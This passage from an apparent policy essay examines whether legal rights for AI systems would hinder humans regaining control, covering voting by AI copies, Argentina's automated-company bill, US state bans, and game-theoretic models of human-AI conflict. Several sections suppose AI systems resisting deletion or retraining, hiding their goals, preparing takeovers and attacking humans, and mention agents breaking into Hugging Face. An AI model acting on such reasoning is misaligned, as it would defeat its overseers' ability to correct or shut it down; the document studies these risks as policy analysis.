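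A legislature could avoid the problem by never giving AI systems the vote. Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about favouring people over minds with an equal moral claim, and they ask whether it would resemble past doctrines of racial supremacy. Even if it did, answering this objection would not require giving each copy a full vote. People could instead represent the interests of digital minds through, for example, an independent office with the power to investigate abuse.

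### Whether protection could make the loss permanent

Rights other than the vote would mainly make it slower or more expensive for people to regain control of AI systems. The delay could still be decisive if a system used the time to spread beyond people's reach. But the law itself would make a loss of control permanent only if people could never remove those rights, and they would have several ways to try.

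The most obvious way to regain control would be to repeal the systems' rights. As long as only people can vote, an ordinary majority can usually take back what an earlier majority granted by statute. That majority might be hard to assemble if many citizens depend on the systems or believe they are conscious. Repeal would be harder still if a court decided that the constitution protected the systems. An amendment to the US constitution needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states could block it. This is a serious obstacle, but public opinion can change, and repeal would remain possible.

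Courts could also act against individual companies. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whose government has proposed companies run by AI agents, argues that legal personhood makes such companies easier to govern. According to Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026), he said the authorities could monitor, fine, disable or dissolve them, or seize their assets. He has a point about thin personhood, because a registered company has a name and a bank account, while software on an unidentified server may have neither.

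Having those powers doesn't guarantee that using them would work. Bayern notes that courts regard dissolution as a drastic remedy and rarely order it over a deadlock among a company's members. A dissolved company continues to exist while somebody settles its affairs, which can take years, and he thinks software could direct even this stage. Dissolving the company wouldn't delete the software, so someone would have to go to the data centre and stop it. In the state administered by AI systems, the same systems that the judge was trying to restrain would produce the police schedule and the court's own records.

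A government could use emergency powers to avoid waiting for a slow court. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights during a war or another emergency threatening the life of the nation. But they cannot suspend the ban on slavery, or the right to life except for deaths that result from lawful acts of war. If a legislature modelled the protection of AI systems on the rights that cannot be suspended, emergency powers might fail when people needed to switch a system off. The government would be much freer to act if the protection were modelled on property rights.

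One country acting alone might not be able to regain control. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an organisation of AI agents willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal could spread across several countries and survive whatever any one government did. If one of those countries gave the agents legal protection, its courts could block foreign requests to hand over the servers. The other countries would then have to persuade or pressure its government. This obstacle could remain even if they repealed all their own laws protecting AI systems.

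People could also break the law, so no statute can make it impossible to regain control while they still have the means to do it. But breaking the law carries risks. Engineers may refuse orders that could send them to prison, and officials who ignore one court ruling may ignore others. Voting rights for a large population of AI copies would be the hardest protection to undo, because people would have to overturn an election result as well as a law.

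A legislature could experiment by giving every right an expiry date, so that each right lapsed unless a majority voted to renew it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, and expiry dates would help to avoid them. Delaware's draft bill would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it, according to Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026). Three years might be soon enough to reconsider property and contract rights, but it would be too late for the right to vote, because in the example above the copies would have had a majority for more than nine months and could renew the right themselves.

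## Whether granting rights would make humans safer

Some researchers favour giving AI systems rights because they expect this to protect people. An AI system that can earn, own and spend has something to lose in a conflict. Expiry dates would make the rights easier to withdraw, but they could defeat this purpose, because a system has less to lose if its rights will soon lapse anyway.

The fullest version of this argument is in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They focus on AI systems of roughly human ability that have goals partly in conflict with people's and can plan around what people are likely to do. People can control weaker systems without granting them rights. If a system could defeat humanity at almost no risk to itself, they think rights would make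 no difference.

### Why each side might attack first

Salib and Goldstein expect owners to delete or retrain their AI systems readily, since a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. But a system can't achieve any of its goals once it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist, and the government would side with the owner. They model this as a game in which each side can either attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. The payoffs are illustrative, and each pair lists the humans' payoff first.

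| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore humans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AI systems | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Like the two firms that handed control to AI, each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

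The result depends on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and peace could hold without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be a different game, and say they chose the hardest one to escape.

Threats of punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear. Humans could instead promise AI systems decent treatment, such as a right not to be deleted or retrained without good reason. In the paper's example, humans still make the AI systems work for them but treat them better. The systems get a payoff of 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone.

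This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI systems would still need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans would then do better to leave the systems alone, and the systems would do better to attack the humans.

The promise is also hard to believe. Whatever the AI systems gain from good treatment, humans lose, so humans always have a reason to break the promise. If AI systems are growing stronger, humans also have a reason to attack while they can still win.

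### Peace through trade

Contracts differ from good treatment because both sides gain. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. The system would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who took or damaged its property. Salib and Goldstein rely on a long series of small deals that ordinary courts can enforce. They do not propose a contract not to fight, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

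In one model of trade between humans and AI systems, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. An AI system that expects humans to attack should still attack first, so a law granting AI systems rights is also useful for showing each side that the other intends to trade.

In the calculation, a reward in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later rewards counted for less, cooperation would generally just need more exchanges to be worth more than attacking. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would total only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking would yield more. The same would be true if each exchange carried a 0.1% chance that humans would end the arrangement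 for good. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but the arrangement requires more patience and trust than Salib and Goldstein suggest.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell, which they might even if AI systems did every job better. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. An AI system short of chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers so that it could use its computing power for something more valuable. But if electricity were scarce instead, people would be competing with the system for it, and Salib and Goldstein concede that the system's best move would be to take the electricity and let people starve.

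People who argue that granting AIs rights would make humans safer also cite research linking trade to peace. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. But the link isn't reliable enough to depend on for survival, because Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914.

### Fewer reasons to lie

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, makes a similar case for the period before AI systems could win a conflict. He expects early agents to have some goals of their own but to be too weak to take over. They could try to escape or ask for freedom. If people respond to every such request by deleting or retraining the system, agents have good reason to hide what they want.

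Barnett's example is a system whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If it stole a factory, people would probably catch it and switch it off, but with the right to own property, it could earn money and buy paper clips openly. He adds that people would lose little by granting rights if developers turned out to be good at giving AI systems the right goals, because those systems could hand their earnings to people. He wants rights to supplement other safeguards, not replace them.

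A critic answered that AI systems would have a reason to deceive people wherever the law drew the line. The paper-clip maker might do even better by owning property and secretly releasing a disease, since AI systems don't fall ill. Barnett replied that people also want different things, and that they mostly obey the law because breaking it would leave them worse off.

Giving AI systems property rights would remove their reason to lie about wanting property, but somebody would still have to make other crimes unprofitable. The police would probably depend heavily on software to catch offenders, as Anthropic already does to monitor its agents.

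### Law as protection for a minority

Barnett's argument is weaker once people have nothing to offer. In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares that situation to choosing a country to retire in. Pensioners have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time if robots use the same law with people as they use among themselves.

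In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he explains why the robots might keep to that law. Many groups could overpower the rest of their society if they coordinated, but they rarely try because nobody could tell where it would end. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he therefore wants people and robots to live intermingled, so that many alliances include both.

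AI systems would be more tempted to break the law as they improved. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a response to Hanson, starts from the idea that powerful AI systems would take a person's property once the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more to them than anything the person could produce with it.

A law can also single out a minority. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. This harmed the whole country, because foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, yet the king and the nobility could do little to stop the seizures. AI systems could tell humans from machines far more easily than inquisitors could tell what someone privately believed.

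*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI system which wanted people to be happy would be far better than one that merely traded with them. That is hard to dispute, but nobody yet knows how to reliably build an AI system that wants this, and Hanson's approach would still matter if developers failed to build one.

Even if Hanson is right, the human pensioners he describes would be safe but not in control. They would own property under laws that AI systems enforced and could change, the comfortable disenfranchisement described earlier.

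### Promises people can break

Rights reassure an AI system only if it expects people to respect them. A simplified calculation, which is not in any of these works, shows how this conflicts with regaining control. Let V be what continued trade is worth to the AI system, A the expected value of a takeover attempt, and p the probability that people revoke its rights. If revocation would leave it with nothing, peace pays when:

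(1 − p)V > A

Suppose trade is worth V = 10 to the AIs if people keep their word, and a takeover attempt is worth A = 6. Trade is then the better choice for the AIs only if p, the probability that people break their word, is below 0.4. If A rises to 8, p must be below 0.2. If A exceeds 10, a takeover attempt is worth more than trade even if people are certain to keep their word.

A larger population of AI systems would raise A by making a takeover more likely to succeed. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 20 to the AI systems and they lose 2 by attempting one. With a 40% chance of success, A = 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 6. At 60%, A would be 10, and even a perfectly reliable promise would make peace no better than an attack. More copies could also do more of the work that people do, which would lower V. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to reproduce partly because AI systems that could easily coordinate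 with many copies of themselves might no longer have enough reason to cooperate with humans.

Many measures that would help people regain control also raise p. If a simple majority can repeal a right, or if the right lapses after three years, an AI system has less reason to count on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes the opposite extreme, in which AI systems own their weights and computing resources as inalienably as people own their bodies. This would lower p as far as any law can. But if such a system ran the payment network described earlier, the central bank might have no lawful way to stop it.

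The conflict is only partial, because p depends on what people are likely to do, and they may be able to revoke a right without being likely to. A reliable means of shutdown also lowers A by making a takeover less likely to succeed. If it cut A from 6 to 3, the AI systems would do better by keeping the peace as long as p was below 0.7. People would be safest if they could stop AI systems but seldom had reason to, and if the AI systems believed both.

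### Shutdown, punishment and political influence

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names four people who worry that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system: Harari; Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international safety report; Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The paper cites Bengio's view that people demanding rights for AI are making a huge mistake, and a Davos panel in January 2026 at which Tegmark and Harari opposed granting robots rights and then building superintelligence.

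The freight company case described earlier supports their worry, because a right not to be destroyed gave its lawyer grounds to delay the shutdown. Alexander and Simon answer that people need an off switch rather than a kill switch. It would suspend the system and keep what people need to restart it, much as Bostrom and Shulman recommend. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), which Alexander and Simon wrote with Frédéric Pinard, points out that an AI system can go offline temporarily without permanent harm.

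American law already lets the state quarantine people, commit them to psychiatric hospitals and detain them before trial. The proposal would adapt these procedures for suspending AI systems. A representative would speak for the suspended system, and the government might have to justify keeping it off at regular reviews. On this view, companies run by AI pose no such problem, because the state can dissolve any company it creates.

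Suspension is also less of a threat than deletion. If a suspended system could expect to keep half the value of its future, revocation would take away only half of V. In the example with V = 10 and A = 6, an attack would then be the better option only if p were above 0.8.

This answer works best for the least dangerous systems. Alexander and Simon suggest recognising only systems that have a firm inclination to act morally and can keep promises, so a plainly hostile system would probably have no rights that could obstruct efforts to control it. But a hostile system might pretend to qualify, and people might discover their mistake only after it had legal representation. Storing the system's state also would not keep its services running.

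Another objection is that prison can't deter an AI system. It has no fixed lifespan to spend in a cell, and another copy might carry on its work. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would give courts something else to take away. A judge could fine a system that owned money, or ban it from a trade, as happens to dishonest lawyers. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much an offence increased the system's power, since preparing for a takeover may harm nobody at first.

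Fines deter companies, which, like AI systems, can't go to prison. But a company may put its riskiest business in a subsidiary with too little money to pay damages. An AI system could avoid fines in a similar way, by having a copy that owned nothing commit the crime, unless courts treated all the copies as one defendant.

Harari's worry that AI-run companies would buy political influence is harder to answer. Salib and Goldstein point out that immigrants and foreign companies can enforce contracts in the United States even though they cannot vote. Governments seldom tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from investing in political influence.

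The comparison with foreign companies fails if AI systems come to own most of a country's wealth, since foreign companies do not own that much. An AI system also has more reason to influence an election if the winners could revoke its rights, so making rights easy to withdraw might worsen the problem. Even if the law banned its political donations, its employees and suppliers could still campaign to protect their own incomes.

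### What people might owe AI systems

The safety argument for granting AI systems rights applies equally to systems that feel nothing, whereas the moral argument depends on what they feel. If an AI system can suffer, hurting it may be wrong for the same reason as hurting a person or an animal, and people may owe it protection even at some risk to themselves. Similarly, few would accept a government enslaving a peaceful minority to make the majority safer.

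Schwitzgebel argues that two beings deserve the same moral consideration unless they differ in some way that matters morally, and it isn't obvious why being made of silicon should matter. Alexander and Simon note that he also rejects two common replies: that a life matters less if someone can copy it, and that whoever creates a being may end it. Choosing to have a child doesn't entitle parents to kill it.

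Nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer, and scientists have not agreed on a test. Alexander and Simon judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for this kind of personhood. If people wrongly denied that millions of copies could suffer, they could cause misery on an enormous scale, but granting rights by mistake might put human lives at risk to protect machines that feel nothing.

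The moral and safety arguments for AI rights can support different rights for different systems. Humans may have reason to bargain with a powerful system even if it feels nothing and has no moral claim. A helpless system that suffers has a strong moral claim but nothing to bargain with. Salib and Goldstein think that contract and property rights would serve both human safety and AI welfare, because AI systems could use them to pursue whatever was good for them. However, these rights would not help a system too weak to earn anything.

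People could accept the moral argument without giving up control. States quarantine patients who have done nothing wrong, and a being can be entitled to decent treatment without being entitled to govern. People could also avoid the dilemma by not building systems that might suffer. Alexander and Simon say a ban may well be the better plan and offer their own as a fallback.

### Rights with conditions

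A legislature could grant some rights and withhold others. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, but not copy or improve themselves freely. They also oppose comprehensive privacy rights, because AI systems could develop dangerous abilities in secret, and because rivals are more likely to fight when they can't judge each other's strength.

Rights could also depend on conduct. AI systems might keep their property and contracts only as long as they did not use their wealth to become more dangerous to people. The law could require them to log their use of computing power and to share copies of their weights. These conditions could make p close to 1 for a system that broke the rules and close to 0 for one that followed them, which would greatly reduce the conflict between reassurance and control.

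Mistakes would set a lower limit on p. If inspectors wrongly took away the rights of one in five law-abiding systems, p for such systems would be 0.2, and in the earlier example they would prefer to attack once A reached 8. A legislature might also respond to a disaster by revoking the rights of every AI system, including law-abiding ones.

Companies can make promises to AI systems without waiting for a legislature. In November 2025, Anthropic published commitments on how it retires and preserves its models. Storing a retired model gives up little control because the model isn't running. A company could go further and offer a model some computing time to pursue its own goals if it disclosed them honestly. Such promises would not bind the government, so they would barely hinder a shutdown.

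A company's promises to an AI system are easier to withdraw than legal rights, so they offer the system less reassurance. The company can fail, change hands or drop a policy, and a system without legal standing can't sue. The company could make its promise harder to break by paying an independent trust to store the system's weights, if the human trustees could take the company to court. Researchers could then test whether such promises made AI systems more honest before a legislature granted rights that it might later struggle to withdraw.

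## Early laws on the legal status of AI

Some legislatures have begun to settle what legal status AI systems can have. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, while Argentina's government proposed in 2026 to allow companies that AI agents could run. Repealing such a law takes a legislature, whereas a company can drop a promise to its AI systems by changing its policy. If these choices are hard to undo, people's legal authority to regain control may later depend on votes that drew little attention at the time.

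### How an early law can outlast its reasons

Railways are a standard example of *path dependence*, in which early choices become harder to change later. According to the economic history article *path dependence*, railway companies save money and improve their service by using the same gauge, the distance between the rails. New lines have therefore nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another. Converting one line makes little sense unless the neighbouring lines are converted too.

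The legal scholar Oona Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, distinguishes three kinds of path dependence. One is *increasing returns*, in which a rule, like a railway gauge, becomes harder to abandon as more people rely on it. If banks learned to lend to companies run by software and insurers learned to price their risks, both would lose if the law allowing such companies were repealed. Another is *evolutionary* path dependence, in which every change starts from what already exists, as in biology. A judge deciding whether an AI agent could sign a lease would probably adapt the rules for companies or employees.

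In *sequencing* path dependence, the order in which people consider the options affects which one wins. Suppose a legislature has three groups of equal size, which rank three policies on AI personhood as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Wait | Limited status |
| B | Limited status | Ban | Wait |
| C | Wait | Limited status | Ban |

Two of the three groups prefer a ban to waiting, two prefer waiting to limited status, and two prefer limited status to a ban. If the legislature first chooses between a ban and waiting, the ban wins but then loses to limited status. If it first chooses between waiting and limited status, waiting wins but then loses to the ban. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

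Courts have less choice about the order, since they take cases as they arrive and usually follow their earlier rulings. *The Path Dependence of the Law* (2009) notes that precedent lets people predict the consequences of their conduct, but makes it harder for judges to adjust to new conditions and perhaps even to notice them. According to *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence*, the US Federal Trade Commission risks closing off policy options by building its privacy rules one case at a time. If a court held that a company run by software had a right to privacy, later judges would start from that ruling when inspectors asked to search the software's memory.

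A legislature can also copy a law without debating it from scratch. Wyoming created the first American limited liability company in 1977 at the request of an oil company, and within about twenty years every other state had followed. Bayern later proposed putting software in control of this type of company. Wyoming's legislators could not have foreseen that use, and by the time anyone did, preventing it meant changing the law in 50 states.

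Repeal usually needs more agreement than doing nothing. To repeal a federal statute in the United States, its opponents normally need the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose that they have a 40% chance of controlling each one, and that the three chances are independent:

chance of being able to repeal = 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

The real chance would be higher, because a party that wins one of the three often wins the others. But the law would still usually survive, even though its opponents were almost as strong as its supporters. In Argentina, for example, a bill to repeal or amend dozens of laws that the government considers obsolete passed the lower house in May 2026 but stalled in the Senate for lack of agreement, according to Mejor Informado's *El Gobierno nacional convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026).

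All this seems to favour waiting until people know more about AI, but waiting runs into the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change how it develops but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choices that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

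### How long laws last

A law may last because the vote that passed it settled the matter, or because people would have wanted it anyway. A study by Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford University, separates these explanations by tracking more than 800 state policies on which Americans have voted in close referendums since 1900. Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

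He compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Luck largely decides whether a proposal gets 50.5% or 49.5% of the vote, so the two groups should be alike in everything except the result. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design. The effect of passing a policy is then:

effect after t years = share of narrowly passed policies in force − share of narrowly failed policies in force

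After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed were also in force, because voters or legislators had adopted them later. The difference of about 40 percentage points means that, for roughly two policies in five, a few votes determined the law a century later. Most of the failed policies that ever passed did so within the first few decades, and the gap hardly closed after that.

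Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. Interest peaks around the vote and then fades, whether or not the policy still suits the electorate. He found no evidence that policies lasted because they persuaded people. The pattern was similar across topics and political leanings, and for policies with large and small effects on public budgets.

Losing a vote can also lead to more votes on the same question. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill and Lang, 2023) used the same method on local referendums on land preservation. Places where a proposal narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such referendums than places where one narrowly passed, and approved about 0.28 more. Advocates tried again and often won, which is consistent with the early catching-up in Freitas-Groff's data.

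These studies give some reason to expect that early laws on AI will last, but we can't tell from them how long. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they directly affected more people or had more news coverage before the vote. The status of AI may stay in the news for decades, which would give legislators more occasions to reconsider it. He also found, in a smaller set of bills in the US Congress, that failed bills often passed later in a weaker form. A legislature that rejected thick personhood for AI might similarly accept a thin version a few years later.

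The greatest difference is that none of the 800 policies created a class of beings that could multiply within months and spend money defending what the law gave them. The subject of a typical referendum also changes more slowly than AI does. A rule on land preservation still concerns the same sort of land after 40 years, whereas a law written for the chatbots of 2022 could soon apply to agents that run factories.

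### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026 Argentina's government sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Some of that law's rules are now used by almost no one. El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* reports that the head of the national companies registry told senators his office had gone ten years without recording a new capital-and-industry partnership, one of the types of company in the 1972 law.

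The new bill would add the *automated company*. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines this as a company of any type that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The company would be the legal person, and the software would remain a tool it uses. If the software harmed someone, the company would have to pay from its own assets.

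President Milei presented the proposal more boldly. CNA reported in July that he described companies whose AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments", and declared Argentina open for business. He argues, mainly on economic grounds, that the first country to write clear rules could attract founders and investment. He already promotes Patagonia's cold weather and energy supply as reasons to build data centres there. Harari replied that giving AI too much power could make companies less accountable.

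Corporate lawyers told CNA that the bill was less radical than Milei made it sound, because an automated company would still need a human administrator to oversee it. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would remain responsible for supervising the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, gave supermarkets without cashiers as an example of what already exists.

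Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the text differently. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, they concluded that the version sent to the Senate allowed a company's board to consist of AI agents instead of people. This matters for regaining control because, if a person must oversee each company, a court can question that person and hold them responsible. With a board of agents, officials might know the company's name and address but find no one who could tell its software to stop.

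Even a human administrator might not provide much control. One person could administer hundreds of automated companies and read almost nothing that their agents did, much as nominee directors lend their names to companies today. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the bill, told senators on 24 June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents weren't running a company, but OpenAI took nine days to connect them to the attack, even with far more staff and expertise than a lone administrator would have.

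The technology entrepreneur Emiliano Kargieman has proposed firmer safeguards: compulsory insurance, a human committee and an off switch. The bill specifies none of them. Under the liability rule, a company pays only from its own assets, so one that owns almost nothing can't compensate its victims. Insurance would help with this and give insurers a reason to inspect the software. The off switch would do the most to help humans regain control, provided that somebody outside the company could use it and it also worked on servers abroad.

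Other parts of the bill could matter as much as Article 14. La Nueva's *El Senado debate la ley de Sociedades que permite armar empresas* explains that most of the law's rules would become defaults that a company's own statutes could override. Public registries could not issue resolutions restricting what the law allows, and companies could submit internal disputes to foreign law. If a registry noticed that hundreds of companies had the same inactive administrator, it might have to ask Congress for a new law before it could demand a second administrator.

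The bill would also recognise *decentralised autonomous organisations*, or DAOs, which operate through programs on a blockchain and let members vote with digital tokens. Members would have to identify themselves, but a representative of the president's office told CNA that DAOs which preferred anonymity could operate outside the scheme without its legal benefits. The state would therefore have a record only of the organisations that chose to register, which are probably the ones it has least reason to worry about.

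Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen por el proyecto* (2026) reports that automated companies became one of the most criticised parts of the reform. The June hearing ended without a committee report. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) describes specialists as still divided when the committee took up the bill again in August. That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that the bloc would seek amendments requiring automated companies to have responsible humans. This suggests that the original wording was at least unclear about whether they were required.

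Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026. Milei called an extraordinary session for that month, in which Congress may consider only the matters on his list. El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira, el gobierno convocó* (2026) gives the 11 items, and the company bill is not among them. Unless Milei adds it, the bill cannot become law before 2027.

People had begun to plan around the proposal anyway. María Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires, told CNA that more than a dozen entrepreneurs from Argentina and abroad had asked her about it. No company can hold the new status yet, so Congress could still drop Article 14 without taking anything from anyone. Once founders have registered companies and hired lawyers like Cano, they will have a financial interest in keeping it.

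### American states that rule out personhood

Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also covers animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. All three laws are in force.

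The lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about rivers and animals as about software. Activists had campaigned for natural features to have rights, as the Whanganui River does in New Zealand. So these states may have set the legal status of AI partly as a by-product of an argument about the environment. That status could persist if attention fades as Freitas-Groff describes.

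Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed more detailed bans. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them personhood. It would also bar them from owning property, marrying, or serving as company directors or officers, and would make people responsible for harm the systems cause. Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, introduced in 2026, would also deny AI systems legal personhood.

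The ban on AI directors is important because a ban on AI personhood alone doesn't stop software from controlling a company. Bayern's method needs only a company that the software directs, so the Idaho and Utah laws don't prevent it. A state that wanted to prevent it would have to require human control of every company and check that the control was real. The Ohio bill comes closer to this, but a founder could still appoint a human manager who had promised to do whatever the software recommended.

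State bans also have limited reach. An ordinary majority in the same state can repeal them, and they do not bind Congress. A company can also register in another state and still do business in Idaho, which is the problem behind charter competition. For now, the bans' main effect is probably to stop a state's courts from gradually extending personhood to AI.

Public opinion favours the bans. In a June 2026 poll, 77% of respondents thought the law should always treat AI as a tool, and 11% thought AI should eventually have rights. These answers concern the systems people know today. In a survey by Caviola and Saad, experts expected about a third of citizens to support civil rights for digital minds within a decade of their creation. If they are right, support would have to triple, a large change but not an unusual one over a generation.

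### The right to compute

In April 2025 Montana enacted a "right to compute" law, which limits the state's power to restrict private ownership and lawful use of computing resources. The state has to show that a restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similarly strict test to laws that restrict free speech. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding such a right to the state's constitution.

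The right belongs to the owner, so it does not protect an AI system that the owner wants to switch off. But an owner who wanted to keep a system running could use the right against the state. A judge would probably still allow officials to shut down a server that was attacking hospitals, because they could show a compelling interest and act against that server alone. Measures taken in advance would be harder to defend. For example, a state rule requiring every large data centre to use chips with expiring licences would restrict thousands of lawful owners because of something that had not happened yet.

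Montana can't use its statute to block federal action, and the state legislature can repeal it. Although the law can hinder oversight, it also requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk-management policy. The law's test would affect efforts to regain control much more if a country wrote it into its constitution.

Argentina is considering a different kind of protection for owners. A bill known as the Súper RIGI would offer large investors in new industries a stable legal regime for 30 years. El Destape's *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI*, which is hostile to the bill, reports that later changes to tax, currency, economic or environmental law could not reduce the profitability of approved projects, that foreign tribunals would hear disputes, and that AI data centres are among the likely beneficiaries. A future Congress could presumably still order a data centre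 to close in an emergency, but a government might delay too long if closing it could lead to a claim for decades of lost profits.

### Whether to ban, grant or wait

A ban on legal rights for AI would be easier to pass now than later. No AI system can yet sue, vote or donate to a campaign, and no industry depends on AI having rights, so a ban would take nothing from anyone. If AI systems already owned companies and had employees, the same ban would need a majority willing to put those people out of work. A ban would also stop courts from granting rights one at a time before any legislature had considered the issue as a whole.

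A legislature could deny AI systems legal personhood and still protect them from abuse, in case some future systems can suffer. Animals aren't legal persons in Idaho, but the state still punishes people for cruelty to them. Human officials could enforce similar protections for AI systems. The possibility of suffering is a stronger objection to a law like the Ohio bill, which declares that AI systems are not sentient, because a legislature can't settle that factual question by voting on it.

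The argument for granting AI systems limited legal status now is that mistakes do the least harm while the systems are weak. Legislators could watch a few hundred registered companies, see how the agents behaved and amend the rules before much depended on them. Registration would also give officials a name and a bank account to act against. Salib and Goldstein's argument also supports starting early, because peace through trade depends on a long series of exchanges, and AI systems may need years of evidence that people keep their contracts.

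But Salib and Goldstein also accept that people can control weak systems without giving them rights. Granting rights today would therefore bring the political drawbacks immediately, while any gain in safety would come later. People can also gain much of the useful experience without granting new rights. Texas and Utah have legal frameworks in which businesses can experiment with AI, and CNA notes that such frameworks may require more human oversight at the start.

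People who think the evidence is too thin support deciding later. Nobody can yet test whether an AI system suffers, and Bostrom and Shulman's advice against making many permanent choices early applies both to banning legal status for AI and to granting it. But while a legislature waits, other people can decide. Founders can use existing company law, judges have to rule on the cases in front of them, and another country may grant the status first. To keep the question open, a legislature would have to stop these developments in the meantime, for instance with a five-year ban on new forms of legal status for AI.

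### Why a grant would be harder to reverse

If Freitas-Groff's results applied to AI laws, a ban and a grant would be about equally persistent. Fading attention would help preserve both, and anyone who wanted to change either would have to win over several institutions at once. But the AI industry might also spend heavily to keep a ban, because companies that own AI systems would lose valuable property if the law gave those systems the right to refuse work.

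A ban is also hard to overturn because an AI system without standing can't challenge the law that denies it standing. Someone else would have to bring the case, much as slaves and married women depended largely on other people to change laws that denied them legal rights. If AI systems did suffer, denying them standing would be a serious injustice that could last a long time.

But under a ban, people would keep control of the decision. An ordinary majority could lift the ban without taking anyone's property or overriding a court order, and any fight over the industry's lobbying would be among people. Granting rights to AI systems would make them participants in the dispute, because a holder of rights can hire lawyers, ask for compensation if the state takes its property, and pay for a campaign against repeal. The legislature could reduce this difference by reserving the power to alter the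 grant later, as American states did with company charters.

A ban on legal status for AI has to apply more widely than a law granting it. A ban keeps AI systems from holding rights only where it is in force, so one country that grants the status can weaken every other country's ban by registering companies that trade abroad. A single country's ban can't weaken other countries' grants in the same way, because founders can avoid it by registering elsewhere.

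A mistaken ban on legal status for AI systems can do great harm and last for decades, but people can still correct it. If the mistake is to grant legal status, people may become less able to correct it each year as the systems that hold it gain money and allies. Anyone mainly concerned with regaining control therefore has reason to start with a ban. Someone who thinks existing systems can probably suffer might reasonably give more weight to the harm a mistaken ban would do before it is corrected.

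### Laws that expire

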